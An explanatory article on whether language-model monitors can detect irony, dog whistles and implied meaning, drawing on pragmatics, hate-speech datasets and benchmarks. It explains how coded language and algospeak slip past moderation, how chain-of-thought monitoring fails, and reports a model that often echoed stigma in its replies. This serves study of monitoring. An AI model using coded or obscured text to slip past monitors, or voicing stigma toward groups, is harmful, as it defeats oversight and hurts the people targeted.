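# Can language model monitors decode irony, dog whistles and implied meaning?

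## What irony, dog whistles and hints ask of a monitor

A language model monitor is a language model that reads another party's text and gives it a label or a suspicion score for an overseer to act on. Online platforms use monitors to moderate posts, and AI developers use them to watch AI agents, which are models that carry out long tasks with little supervision. Much of what an overseer would want to know is implied rather than stated. People use sarcasm and hints, and some choose expressions that part of the audience will understand differently from everyone else. Philosophers and linguists have studied these habits for decades, and their work helps explain how a monitor can read every word correctly and still miss what the writer meant.

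### What a monitor takes in and gives out

OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025), the announcement of two models built for this work, describes a common design. The model takes in a piece of content and a policy, which a developer writes in ordinary text. A gaming forum's policy might describe posts that discuss cheating, and a review site's might describe reviews that look fake. The model writes out its reasoning, called a chain of thought, and then a conclusion about where the content falls. The conclusion can be as coarse as one of two words. In the software wrapper that Mozilla.ai documents on its page *gpt-oss-safeguard*, every reply ends in "violation" or "safe", and the score field stays empty. Other monitors return a number, and somebody has to pick the threshold above which a message counts as suspicious. In both cases, the developer decides what action to take, if any.

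Older classifiers learn from thousands of labelled examples rather than from a policy, so changing a rule means retraining them. OpenAI reports that they can still outperform the reasoning model when good labels are plentiful, and it runs small, fast classifiers first to decide which content the slower model should read. This saves a good deal of computing, but a message that looks harmless may never reach the model that could have decoded it.

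Agent monitoring follows a similar pattern. *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a system with several layers: probes that read a model's internal activity, a model-based reviewer, an investigative agent, a further automated investigation and finally people who respond. According to *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (monika_j and Hobbhahn, 2026), AI monitors are now the main oversight of the agents that developers run internally. One reason is the volume of material to review. *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) describes an investigation by METR, an independent evaluation group, into a hack by a swarm of AI agents. The agents left about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens (word fragments) long, and METR's small team spent roughly $400,000 on using models to help read them.

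A monitor of this kind often reads the agent's chain of thought as well as its actions. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) describes the purpose as detecting dangerous actions. This can work only if the incriminating reasoning appears in a form the monitor can read.

### From words to meaning

The philosopher H. P. Grice gave the standard account of how people convey more than they say. He called the extra meaning an implicature. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Implicature*, Alan asks Barb whether she is going to Paul's party, and Barb replies that she has to work. Alan understands that she isn't going, although she hasn't said so and her sentence doesn't mean that.

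*Logic and Conversation* (Grice, 1975) sets out a pattern of reasoning by which Alan could conclude that Barb is not going to the party. Barb has literally said only that she has to work, which does not answer his question. But Alan assumes that she is cooperating, and Grice's Cooperative Principle holds that people generally make the contribution that the purpose of the conversation requires. Grice's four groups of maxims require speakers to give enough information, say what they believe and have evidence for, be relevant, and be clear. If Barb is being relevant, she must think that her work bears on the party. Alan knows that people cannot normally work and attend a party at the same time, so he supposes that Barb thinks she will not be going. Barb knows that Alan can work this out and does nothing to stop him, so she has implicated that she is not going.

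Few people reason through these steps consciously, but Grice required only that a hearer could. To do so, the hearer needs the sentence, the conversation so far, some knowledge of the world, and a view of what the other person is trying to do. If Alan had asked what Barb was doing that day, the same reply would have told him that she was going to work. A monitor that sees only one message from a thread may lack the context that determines its meaning.

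A speaker can cancel an implicature without contradicting herself. Barb could have added that she might be able to leave early, and she would no longer have been implying a refusal. Implicatures can also be indeterminate. Grice's first example is a man who says of a friend with a new job in a bank that he "hasn't been to prison yet". He might mean that the friend is easily tempted or has treacherous colleagues. Several readings fit, and the list may be open-ended, which makes it hard to score a model against a single correct answer.

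Grice's account has serious critics. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reviews the objection that his reasoning also predicts implications that speakers don't convey. Someone who says that some athletes smoke usually conveys that not all do, supposedly because a fully informative speaker would have said "all" if it were true. The same argument works for "several", yet nobody who says "some athletes smoke" conveys that "several athletes smoke" is false. A monitor that reasoned this way without restraint would find hints that speakers never intended.

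The assumption that speakers are cooperating is even shakier. A prosecutor might ask a defendant whether he was in the bank on the day of a robbery, and the defendant might answer, "I took my mother to the hospital that day." The answer implies that he was elsewhere, and he may intend it to mislead. Monitors deal with people and systems whose aims may oppose the overseer's, and the messages they read are usually addressed to somebody else. A monitor is often in the position of the child in Grice's example, where two adults are deliberately obscure so that they will understand each other but the child listening will not.

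### Irony

Irony is saying one thing to convey another, often the opposite. Sarcasm is irony aimed at a target, though the two words are interchangeable in many datasets. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a truck driver in a blizzard tells his dispatcher that the weather is lovely. A listener who believes him makes a literal error, which means taking the words at face value when the speaker meant something else.

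Grice explained irony as an open breach of the maxim of truthfulness. The remark is so plainly false that the hearer looks for another meaning and settles on the contradictory one. This works well when the falsity is plain, but the dispatcher is in sunny Denver and may not know about the blizzard. Even an obvious falsehood shows only that the speaker means something else, not what they mean, since metaphors are often obviously false too.

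Two later theories describe what the ironist is doing. On the echoic theory, which Dan Sperber and Deirdre Wilson developed, the speaker echoes a view that somebody holds, or might hold, to mock it. On the pretence theory, from Clark and Gerrig's *On the pretense theory of irony* (1984), the speaker pretends to be an injudicious person addressing an uninitiated audience, and expects the real audience to see through the act. Wilson argues that the two are distinct, and that standard irony needs the echo but not the pretence. On either view, a monitor must do more than reverse the sentence's meaning. It must recognise whose opinion the speaker is attacking, or what sort of person the speaker is impersonating. A post that repeats a bigot's slogan to ridicule it may use exactly the same words as a sincere post.

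### Dog whistles and other codes

A dog whistle is an expression with an innocent meaning for the general public and a second meaning for an in-group. *From Dogwhistles to Bullhorns* (Mendelsohn, Le Bras and colleagues, 2023) uses "cosmopolitan" as its main example. In a 2019 speech, the US senator Josh Hawley called for an end to "the cosmopolitan experiment". Many listeners would hear a complaint about worldly, well-travelled people, but others heard an attack on Jews, because antisemites use "cosmopolitan" to mean "Jewish". A speaker can plausibly deny intending the second meaning because the out-group knows only the innocent one.

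Robert Henderson and Elin McCready divide dog whistles into two types, which McCready (2020) explains with examples from political speech in *Dogwhistles, Trust and Ideology*. A Type I dog whistle signals only who the speaker is. When George W. Bush spoke of "wonder-working power" in the American people, most of the audience heard a pleasant platitude, while some Christians recognised a phrase from their own worship and took Bush for one of them, though the claim itself was the same for both groups. A Type II dog whistle also changes what the message conveys. Everyone understands "inner city" as a place, but part of the audience takes it to mean Black neighbourhoods, and so hears a remark about work habits in inner cities as a remark about Black people.

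Henderson and McCready model the first type as a problem in probability. A listener hears a message m and asks how likely it is that the speaker has a certain persona p, meaning a social identity such as "opponent of vaccines". By Bayes' rule,

P(p | m) ∝ P(p) × P(m | p).

How much a phrase changes a listener's belief about the speaker's persona depends on how common the listener already thought that persona was and how strongly they associate the phrase with it. Take "big pharma", a phrase common in anti-vaccine circles, and suppose, with invented numbers, that two listeners both think 10% of speakers oppose vaccines. One knows the phrase's history and expects it from half of the opponents but only 5% of everyone else. After hearing it, this listener puts the probability that the speaker opposes vaccines at about 53%. The other expects the phrase equally from both groups and stays at 10%.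 A speaker gains by using the phrase when the listeners who notice the association tend to approve and those who would disapprove miss it. The added meaning of a Type II dog whistle depends on recognising the persona first, so a reader who misses the persona also misses that meaning.

Whether a monitor understands a dog whistle as an in-group or out-group listener would therefore depends on what it has learned about the phrase. Skill at inferring what speakers mean is a poor substitute for that knowledge. McCready argues that dog whistles are not ordinary implicatures. "Downtown neighborhoods" describes much the same places as "inner city" but doesn't carry the same signal, so the effect depends on the particular phrase. In-group listeners also already know what the phrase signals, so they don't have to work out why the speaker chose it.

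Coded language disguises a meaning that some readers are expected to recover. Dog whistles are one kind. Another is algospeak, which users adopt to get past automatic moderation while staying understandable to a wide audience. *Beyond Surface Forms* (Firoozfar, Abolhasani and colleagues, 2026) gives the examples of "coc@!ne" for cocaine and a row of three emojis for "porn star". The disguised meaning may be harmless, as when someone wants to discuss a sensitive subject without having the post removed. Users replace codes once outsiders recognise them, so a list of known terms goes out of date.

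### The monitor's job in four steps

The job comes apart into four steps, and a monitor can fail at any of them.

1. **Infer the meaning.** The monitor works out what the writer conveys from the words, the context and general knowledge, as Alan did with Barb.
2. **Know or discover the code.** If an expression has a second meaning, the monitor must either have learned it already or notice from the way people use it that something is off.
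3. **Judge whether the writer intended that meaning.** Plenty of people say "cosmopolitan" and mean worldly.
4. **Decide whether to flag.** This depends on the policy and on the cost of mistakes, as well as on the meaning.

A reader who has spotted a code can easily overlook intent. The philosopher Saul (2018) distinguishes intentional dog whistles from unintentional ones, and people do repeat phrases whose history they don't know. In 2016 the US presidential candidate Jill Stein criticised the influence of "big pharma" on the approval of medicines. She said she thought vaccines worked, yet many people online called her an anti-vaxxer because of such phrases. They recognised the code but, by her own account, misjudged her views. The last step, deciding whether to remove a post, is separate from judging intent. A historian who quotes an antisemitic speech uses the code knowingly, but few policies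 would prohibit that post.

*Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) makes a comparable division for an agent's chain of thought, listing three ways monitoring can fail: the text omits the information, the text contains it in a form that is hard to understand, or the text states it clearly and the monitor still predicts wrongly. An unfamiliar code makes text hard to understand, but skill at decoding doesn't help when the information is absent.

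### Cued and uncued detection

In cued detection the model is told that a hidden meaning may be present, while in uncued detection it must notice by itself. A model may be able to do the first but not the second. Mendelsohn and colleagues cued a language model through their prompts. In some they defined a dog whistle and asked the model to complete a sentence saying what an expression "secretly means". In others they left out the definition, the word "secretly", or both. Even in the barest version they pointed to one expression and asked for its meaning, which is more help than a monitor gets from a stream of ordinary posts.

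A developer can write the cue into the policy, telling the monitor to look for coded antisemitism. The cue then applies to every message the monitor reads, and nearly all of them are innocent, so whether it is worth including depends on how many false alarms it causes.

### Counting hits and false alarms

Suppose a monitor reads 1,000 messages, and 20 of them carry the hidden meaning the overseer cares about. The monitor flags 50 messages, 15 of them correctly.

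| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden meaning present | 15 | 5 | 20 |
| Innocent | 35 | 945 | 980 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

The base rate is the share of all messages that carry the meaning, here 20 of 1,000, or 2%. Recall is the share of those messages that the monitor flags, 15 of 20, or 75%. Precision is the share of flags that are correct, 15 of 50, or 30%. The false-positive rate is the share of innocent messages that the monitor flags, 35 of 980, or about 3.6%. F1 is the harmonic mean of recall and precision, which is low if either is low. Here it is 2 × 0.75 × 0.30 / (0.75 + 0.30), or about 43%.

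Plain accuracy can be very misleading, because a monitor that flagged nothing would classify about 98% of these messages correctly. Many papers report macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for each label, but this can also make a monitor look better than it is. The F1 for "innocent" is about 98% here, which brings the macro-F1 up to roughly 70%.

Precision also depends on the base rate. With 75% recall and a 3.6% false-positive rate, about 95% of flags are right if half of the messages carry the hidden meaning, but only about 2% are right if one message in 1,000 does. Test sets tend to have base rates near the high end of that range, because researchers need enough positive cases to measure performance. Firoozfar and colleagues sampled posts likely to contain coded language, and 44.8% of their 2,000 posts did.

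## How implied statements are written down and scored

A hint can have several defensible readings, as Grice's prison remark does, but researchers still need an answer to score a model against. They usually pay people to read each post and write a plain sentence stating what it implies, which serves as the answer key. Some sarcasm datasets take their labels from the writers themselves, but people who post veiled abuse are unlikely to explain it to researchers, so answer keys for implied hate mostly record what readers understood.

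### Seven questions about one post

"We shouldn't lower our standards to hire more women" contains no rude words, but most listeners will gather that the speaker thinks women are less qualified. In *Social Bias Frames*, Sap, Gabriel and colleagues (2019) wanted models to spell out such implications. They collected 44,671 posts from Reddit, Twitter and hate sites into the Social Bias Inference Corpus, and three crowd workers answered up to seven questions about each post.

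One of the milder posts comes from somebody whose problem with Korean artists is being unable to pronounce their names. These are the answers on record:

| Question | Possible answers | Answer for this post |
|---|---|---|
| Could it offend anyone? | yes, maybe, no | yes |
| Did the writer mean to offend? | yes, probably, probably not, no | no |
| Is it lewd? | yes, maybe, no | no |
| Does it target a group? | yes, no | yes |
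| Which group? | free text, with suggestions | Korean folks |
| What does it imply about the group? | free text | "have weird names" |
| Might the writer belong to the group? | yes, maybe, no | no |

Workers saw the question about groups only if they had marked the post as possibly offensive. For each group, they then wrote two to four stereotypes in simple patterns, such as "women are" plus an adjective.

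Separating offence from intent is useful here because the post could hurt somebody even though its writer apparently meant no harm. The answer about intent is still a guess by someone who doesn't know the writer. The implied statement is more debatable. The writer complained of not being able to say the names, and a generous reader might think that this implies nothing about Koreans. A model that took this view would lose marks because the answer key lists "have weird names" as the implied statement.

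Pairs of workers gave the same answer about offensiveness 76% of the time, about intent 75%, and about whether the post targeted a group 74%. Krippendorff's alpha corrects for agreement due to chance, with 0 meaning no more agreement than chance would produce and 1 meaning perfect agreement. Alpha was 0.51 for offensiveness, 0.46 for intent and 0.48 for group targeting. The correction matters most when one answer is rare. Workers agreed 94% of the time on whether the writer might belong to the group, but alpha was only 0.17 because they said yes to just 4.6% of posts, and two people guessing at that rate would agree about 91% of the time.

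Sap and colleagues let the workers word their free-text answers differently. The corpus contains 32,028 different implied statements about 1,414 groups, and the team compared a model's sentence with all the sentences recorded for that post.

### Labelling the tweets of hate groups

The second widely used answer key comes from *Latent Hatred* (ElSherief, Ziems and colleagues, 2021), which started with 4.7 million tweets that accounts from eight kinds of US hate group had posted between 2015 and 2017. The researchers kept tweets containing words typical of each ideology, then removed any that an older classifier or a list of slurs marked as openly offensive. Only 3.2% of the hateful tweets in the finished dataset contain a swear word, against 28.5% in the Social Bias Inference Corpus.

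Three crowd workers first sorted each tweet into explicit hate, implicit hate or no hate. The majority vote labeled 933 tweets explicit hate, 4,909 implicit hate and 13,291 no hate, though all three workers agreed on only 45.6% of the tweets.

The team then sorted the implicit tweets into six categories: white grievance, incitement, claims of inferiority, irony, stereotypes and misinformation, and threats. Crowd workers could not do this reliably, with agreement below 30%, so the team trained three research assistants over seven practice batches. The assistants reached a kappa (another agreement statistic that corrects for chance) of 0.61 on 150 new tweets and 0.55 on a later check. They considered about 15% of the tweets that the crowd had labeled implicit hate to be harmless, and the team removed these, which reduced the set from 4,909 to 4,153.

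Some categories were now very small, so the team added posts from other datasets and tweets picked out by its own classifier, bringing the total to 6,346. Two annotators wrote down the target and the implied statement for each post. In one tweet, the writer asks how Mexico is doing these days and tells the reader that people come here "because you couldn't build it". The tweet was labeled as implicit hate in the inferiority category, with Mexicans as the target and "mexicans are incompetent" as the implied statement.

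### How well early models found implicit hate

The best detector that ElSherief and colleagues trained used BERT, a small language model from 2018, and reached an F1 of 70.4%, with 73.2% recall and 67.8% precision. Google's Perspective API, a public toxicity scorer that was not trained on these tweets, reached an F1 of 55.2%. BERT missed 36.3% of incitement and 29.6% of white grievance, but only 9.3% of irony and 5.5% of threats. The irony and threat figures probably understate how often BERT would miss such tweets elsewhere. The team had used a classifier to find more tweets, which raised irony from 134 tweets to 797 and threats from 57 to 666, and it warned that tweets chosen this way may be easier for a classifier to detect.

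Of 100 missed posts checked by hand, 15% contained coded symbols, such as triple brackets around a word to mark somebody as Jewish, and another 15% were ironic. In 25%, the hostility lay in how the writer framed a person or group, as when a headline mentions that three convicts are Muslims. In the false alarms, the detector gave too much weight to words such as "Jew" and "Black", which were common in the hateful training tweets.

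Sap and colleagues trained a version of OpenAI's GPT-2 for the Social Bias Inference Corpus, where it detected offensive posts with an F1 of 78.8%. It never predicted that the writer of a test post might belong to the group under discussion.

### Marking one sentence against another

Both teams also had their models write the implied statements, and scored them mainly by word overlap. BLEU counts the words and short phrases that the model's sentence shares with the human one. ROUGE-L measures the longest series of words that appear in both in the same order, with gaps allowed. Both scores are easy to compute and repeatable, but neither measures meaning. If the correct answer is "have weird names", a model that wrote "have beautiful names" would match two of the three words and get a ROUGE-L score of 67%, while "are called strange things" would get zero.

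GPT-2's implied statements scored 52.2 on BLEU and 46.5 on ROUGE-L in the Social Bias Inference Corpus, well below its scores for naming the target group (77.0 and 71.3). On *Latent Hatred*, the best BLEU score for implied statements was 58.9 when averaged over the two human answers, and 16 points higher (75.3) when only the closer answer counted.

ElSherief and colleagues argue that such scores are too pessimistic, because a model can give the right meaning in different words from the annotator's. Their examples only partly support this. The model's answer "Muslims are killers" is close to the human answer, "muslims are violent". But for another tweet, GPT-2 wrote "whites have been driven out of the country" where the annotator had written "minorities want to take over the world", which is a different claim.

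A monitor can also get credit for flagging the right post for the wrong reason. In one joke from the Social Bias Inference Corpus, which depends on a stereotype about basketball, a Black pupil misses the bin with a paper ball and his teacher calls him a disgrace to his race. The model's explanation was "black people are trash", which seems to come more from the mention of a bin than from the joke. A monitor with this explanation would have flagged the right post but missed the basketball stereotype. Sap and colleagues found that the model did best when the stereotype shared words with the post and otherwise produced generic prejudiced statements.

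Comparing embeddings is meant to fix the problem with synonyms. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a word or sentence, and texts with related meanings tend to get similar numbers. Sap's team used a measure called word mover's distance, which adds up how far the words of one sentence are from those of the other. Its results can differ sharply from word-overlap scores. When GPT-2 sampled its answers instead of always taking the most likely next word, the target groups it named got the best distance and the best BLEU score of any version in development tests, but their ROUGE-L score fell from 64.6 to 33.7.

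Embeddings also tend to capture a text's topic better than its stance. Muhamad and Sari (2026), in *Aligning Implied Statements for Implicit Hate Speech Generalizability*, looked up posts' nearest neighbours in a hate detector's embeddings. They found a post objecting to the phrase "immigrants are disgusting" close to one calling immigrants rats. A scoring method with the same weakness would give a high score to an explanation that got the writer's attitude backwards.

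### People as judges

Human judges can recognise a paraphrase of a statement and notice when its meaning has been reversed. *RAGing Against Misogyny* (Crescenzi, Muti and colleagues, 2026) used human judges to check how Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta, detected and explained implicit misogyny in 2,344 English posts from the two datasets above and 1,120 Italian Facebook comments. The model flagged 97% of the English posts. With English prompts, it flagged 77% of the Italian comments from the text alone and 89% when it was also given the headline people were commenting on. Every post and comment was misogynistic, so a model that flagged everything would have scored 100%, and the figures don't measure false alarms.

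Two of the researchers then scored explanations for 100 posts in each language, without knowing which system had written each one. An explanation got 2 for identifying the hidden assumption with clear support, 1 for getting part of it, and 0 for contradicting the post or making something up. The English explanations averaged 1.35 and the Italian ones 0.59. In Italian, the model usually flagged the post but usually could not explain why properly. For example, it explained a sarcastic comment about "female superiority" as a point about women's greater awareness and autonomy.

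Giving the model passages from two books on misogyny as background raised its score for Italian explanations to 0.93 and its Italian detection rate to 92%. In English, the same passages cut detection from 97% to 72% and hardly changed the explanation score.

Human preferences can also be misleading. The raters picked their favourite explanation for each post, and in English they chose one written with background material in 86 cases and one written without it in 27. But the explanations with background material were no more faithful to the posts on average (1.31 against 1.35). People may prefer more specific answers. Explanations with background material also had more chances to be picked, because there were up to three of them for each post and only one without.

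### Models as judges

Hiring experts to read thousands of outputs is expensive, so researchers increasingly use a language model as the judge. Fong, Jiang and colleagues (2026) did this for *SDARE-Bench*, a test of stigma, the social marks that lead people to devalue or exclude somebody. Two psychologists rated 100 items on a scale from 0 to 2, and their ratings differed by 0.15 on average. Llama-3.1-70B differed from the experts by 0.27 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 by 0.36, so the team used Llama to check the rest. A small average gap can be misleading if most items deserve the same score, because a judge that gave every item that score would look accurate.

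SDARE-Bench also takes its answer key from an unusual source, the labels in the plans used to write its items. For each item, a model first wrote a plan that specified the scenario, one of 93 stigmas, the stereotype, prejudice and discrimination to convey, and each speaker's role. GPT-5 or Gemini 2.5 Pro then turned the plan into a question from one user or an eight-turn conversation among four people. The correct answers therefore record what the writing model was told to imply, whether or not a reader would pick it up. The check on this was loose, because SDARE-Bench kept items meant to contain stigma if Llama gave them any score above zero for matching the plan.

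The finished benchmark has 1,138 user questions and 1,388 group conversations, none of which set off any of five harmful-content detectors. Eight open-weight models (models that anyone can download) had to say whether each item contained stigma and to identify its parts. Averaged over the eight, the results were:

| What the model had to identify | Single user, accuracy | Group conversation, accuracy |
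|---|---|---|
| Whether stigma is present | 69.1% | 74.3% |
| Stereotype | 52.9% | 40.9% |
| Prejudice | 47.6% | 33.8% |
| Discrimination | 51.7% | 43.1% |

Models noticed stigma more often in group conversations but described it less well, perhaps because these conversations contain more clues that something is wrong and more people to keep track of. Adding definitions of the labels made little difference to most scores. Some errors could still come from the answer key, because a conversation can easily suggest both fear and disgust when its plan named only one. The models are also much weaker than the strongest available in late 2026.

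A second task comes closer to testing uncued detection, because the models answered the user or the group with no mention of stigma in their instructions. DeepSeek-V3.1 had correctly judged whether stigma was present in 98.1% of group conversations, but only 9.9% of its replies to them objected to the stigma, and 65.1% expressed stigma themselves. A trained classifier labelled most of these replies. An overseer who relied on the model to object would seldom have been alerted. The low rate of objection doesn't prove that the model failed to detect the stigma, since it may have detected it and gone along with the group anyway.

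### How implicit is "implicit" hate?

A post can avoid slurs and still state a prejudice outright. *Latent Hatred* removed tweets with offensive words but kept an explicit one saying that Muslims always want to kill someone. Crescenzi's team also found slurs and crude jokes among its supposedly implicit English posts. Models may therefore score highly on such data while inferring little implied meaning.

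Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *ImpScore*, tried to measure the difference. They define implicitness as the distance between what a sentence literally means and what it conveys. "You are talking too loudly" should score low, and "I'm finding it a bit hard to concentrate", said to the same noisy person, should score high. Their program turns a sentence into an embedding and extracts two shorter lists of numbers from it, one for the literal meaning (s) and one for the conveyed meaning. It converts the second list into the same space as the first, giving p, and computes

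I = 1 − cos(s, p).

The cosine is 1 when the two lists point in the same direction and −1 when they point in opposite directions, so the score runs from 0 (fully explicit) to 2.

The program learned what the two lists should contain from 112,580 pairs of sentences, each with one implicit and one explicit sentence. The two sentences shared a meaning in only half of the pairs. Training penalized the program unless it scored the implicit sentence at least 0.5 higher than the explicit one. On pairs held out from training, it scored the implicit sentence higher 95% of the time. In a small study, ten people ranked sets of four sentences by implicitness, and the program's rankings matched the intended order about as well as theirs did.

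ImpScore reads one sentence at a time, which is a serious limitation for a measure of implied meaning. Barb's "I have to work" would get the same score whatever Alan had asked her. The implicit training sentences also averaged 110 characters, compared with 67 for the explicit ones, so the program may have learned to respond to length or style.

Even so, ImpScore gave a low average score to the hateful sentences in *ToxiGen* (2022), all of which were supposedly implicit. The dataset contains more than 274,000 machine-written sentences about 13 minority groups, half of them toxic and half harmless. *Hate Speech Targets Detection in Parler using BERT* (2023) describes how ToxiGen's makers gave GPT-3 example sentences to continue and used a toxicity classifier during generation to steer it towards subtle text. People took 90.5% of the machine-written examples they saw for human writing, and training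 on the dataset improved detectors on three collections of human posts. Wang's team suggests that the low scores may mean language models are worse than people at being indirect. That was a fair reading of GPT-3's output, but it is weak evidence about models several generations newer.

The team also grouped hateful sentences by implicitness score and had GPT-4-Turbo, Llama-3.1-8B and OpenAI's moderation tool judge them. On *ToxiGen* and one other dataset, all three caught fewer hateful sentences as implicitness rose, and very few at the top of the scale. On a third dataset, the two language models caught more again in the highest band, perhaps because the sentences there were nearly alike.

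A single score can't show what makes a sentence hard to interpret. Wang, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Sledgehammer or Scalpel?*, sort posts by the information a reader lacks. A reader needs to know the history to see that calling the Atlantic a big cup of bubble tea alludes to enslaved people thrown overboard, and needs to know the situation to tell whether calling a woman "brave" for wearing an outfit is mockery. The team found that GPT-4 and Llama 3 with ordinary prompts did worse than systems that added explanations or structured argument. *Measuring and Mitigating Toxicity in Large Language Models* (2026) cites a similar finding by Zeng and colleagues that GPT-4o often misread hateful metaphors.

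### Training detectors on implied statements

If annotators have written out what posts mean, a detector might learn from their sentences as well as from the labels. This could help it work on new datasets, where detectors have long struggled. Yin and Zubiaga (2021), in *Towards generalisable hate speech detection*, reviewed studies in which detectors lost 30 points of macro-F1 or more when researchers tested them on a different dataset, apparently because they had learned the topics and vocabulary of the original one.

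Muhamad and Sari train a detector on three texts at a time: a hateful post, its implied statement, and a harmless post that the detector could easily confuse with it. Training pulls the embedding of the post towards the implied statement and pushes it away from the harmless post. The penalty is

max(0, d(post, implied statement) − d(post, harmless post) + α),

where d is the distance between two embeddings and α is a margin. It reaches zero once the harmless post is further away than the implied statement by at least α. The harmless post has to be a near miss, because the detector would learn little from one that it could already tell apart. For harmless posts, which have no implied statement, a copy with some synonyms swapped in takes its place.

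The experiments used BERT and HateBERT, a version of BERT further trained on posts from banned Reddit communities. The table also includes a third dataset, DynaHate, which people wrote partly to fool detectors. The figures are macro-F1 scores.

| Trained on → tested on | BERT, labels only | BERT, with implied statements | HateBERT, labels only | HateBERT, with implied statements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
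| *Latent Hatred* → same | 77.7 | 78.3 | 76.5 | 76.4 |
| *Latent Hatred* → Social Bias | 56.9 | 61.4 | 58.8 | 65.0 |
| *Latent Hatred* → DynaHate | 53.3 | 59.2 | 54.8 | 60.8 |
| Social Bias → same | 83.7 | 84.1 | 84.1 | 84.4 |
| Social Bias → *Latent Hatred* | 59.7 | 61.8 | 59.0 | 60.6 |
| Social Bias → DynaHate | 60.3 | 62.0 | 60.2 | 60.4 |

Training with implied statements adds four to six points to a detector's score on other datasets when it is trained on *Latent Hatred*, and at most about two when it is trained on the Social Bias Inference Corpus. A control supports the idea that the statements themselves helped the detectors trained on *Latent Hatred*. When Muhamad and Sari replaced them with synonym-swapped copies of the posts, HateBERT's score on the Social Bias posts dropped from 65.0 to 58.2. But a rival method that needs only groups of similar posts with the same label, and no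 implied statements, scored 65.2 on that test with BERT, compared with 61.4 for Muhamad and Sari's method. Every detector still loses between 11 and 24 points on unfamiliar data. These are small models of an old design, so the table shows how much the annotations can help in training, not how well a current model would perform.

### When annotators disagree

Low agreement between annotators may mean that some of them were careless or confused, or that the post conveys different things to different people. Some of the disagreement in these projects was confusion. Crescenzi's two raters began with a kappa of 0.45 for English explanations and 0.51 for Italian ones. They discussed their disagreements, clarified the instructions, and rated those cases again separately, which raised agreement to 0.70 and 0.93. Part of that rise was inevitable once each had heard the other's view. Still, it suggests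 that they had differed more in how they applied the scale than in how they read the posts.

Majority voting can mislabel dog whistles when few annotators know the code. An annotator who sees only the innocent meaning of "cosmopolitan" is accurately reporting how the out-group understands it. Suppose that one annotator in ten knows a particular code and that three annotators vote on each post. Two or more of them will know the code only about 3% of the time, so the majority will label nearly every post that uses it harmless. A model that recognised the code would then be scored as wrong. Adding annotators would make this worse, because a majority would be even less likely to know the code.

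The choice of annotators affects the answer key. In the Social Bias Inference Corpus, 82% of the workers were white and all lived in the United States or Canada. Sap and colleagues tried to reduce the effect by asking whether a post could offend *anyone*. Workers could then say yes without being offended themselves, but they still had to know who might be. Sap and colleagues also warned that labels can be biased against dialects, which can lead monitors to wrongly flag minority speech.

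Keeping each annotator's answer, along with what that person knew, would be more useful for a monitor than keeping only the majority answer. If two people who know a community's slang call a post a threat and eight outsiders see nothing, averaging their answers rates the post 20% threatening. The overseer would learn more from knowing that both people who knew the slang saw a threat.

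## Working out what a speaker implies in conversation

Most people who imply something want to be understood. When a wife points at a full bag of rubbish and asks her husband whether he is going out, she expects him to take the rubbish with him. Understanding a hint like this is the first of the monitor's four steps. Researchers can test this step without worrying about secret codes or speakers who would deny what they meant.

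### From short stories to sitcom dialogue

The rubbish example comes from PragMega, a set of questions about seven kinds of conversational inference. *A fine-grained comparison of pragmatic language understanding in humans and language models* (Hu, Floyd and colleagues, 2022) compares seven language models' answers to these questions with those of 374 people. Most items consist of a short story, a remark by one of the characters and a few possible interpretations of the remark, including a literal one.

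The models did worst on humour, irony and flouted maxims. A speaker flouts a maxim by breaking it so openly that the hearer looks for a reason. For example, when Leslie asks Jane about the man she was with last night, Jane replies that the latte here is unbelievable, and Leslie can infer that Jane doesn't want to discuss him. On humour, OpenAI's text-davinci-002, one of the two best models, chose the right punchline only 55% of the time.

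When the larger models were wrong, it was usually because they took the speaker literally. Removing the story hurt performance on irony more than on any other task, for both people and models. But the models still did reasonably well on most tasks when the researchers shuffled the story's words, so part of their success probably came from vocabulary alone.

Those models are long out of date. Cao, Korhonen and Liu (2026), in *PILAPS*, tested eight newer ones on 1,886 multiple-choice questions, half in English and half in Mandarin Chinese. The questions cover eight phenomena and come from three sources. In each language, 165 are PragMega items, with names and idioms adapted for Chinese readers. Another 718 give a question and an indirect reply, such as "I'm more of a night owl" in response to a question about being a morning person, and the model must classify the reply as yes or no. The last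 60 use longer dialogue from a sitcom, *The Big Bang Theory* in English and *My Own Swordsman* in Chinese, with 20 items each on humour, irony and flouted maxims.

The table gives the English results for those three phenomena, as percentages of correct answers. "Written" means the PragMega items and "dialogue" means the sitcom items. Random guessing would score 20% on humour and 25% on the other two.

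| | Humour, written | Humour, dialogue | Irony, written | Irony, dialogue | Maxims, written | Maxims, dialogue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 100 | 78 | 97 | 95 | 98 | 87 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 93 | 62 | 80 | 85 | 85 | 65 |
| Qwen3-32B | 73 | 50 | 77 | 50 | 73 | 52 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 63 | 27 | 65 | 48 | 75 | 47 |
| Qwen3-8B | 57 | 28 | 52 | 47 | 57 | 43 |
| Qwen3-4B | 45 | 40 | 49 | 40 | 52 | 43 |
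| Llama-3-8B | 35 | 30 | 53 | 35 | 43 | 40 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 23 | 18 | 51 | 35 | 63 | 45 |
| Native speakers | – | 66 | – | 85 | – | 79 |

Averaged over humour, irony and flouted maxims, every model did worse on dialogue than on written items in both English and Chinese. The eight-model average fell from 65% to 50% in English and from 61% to 48% in Chinese. Gemini 3.5 Flash still beat the native English speakers on all three phenomena, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash matched them on irony. The other six models were 16 to 48 points below the native speakers on humour, 35 to 50 on irony and 27 to 39 on flouted maxims. In Chinese, Gemini scored 85% on humour against 67% for native speakers, 95% on irony against 90%, and 90% on maxims against 91%.

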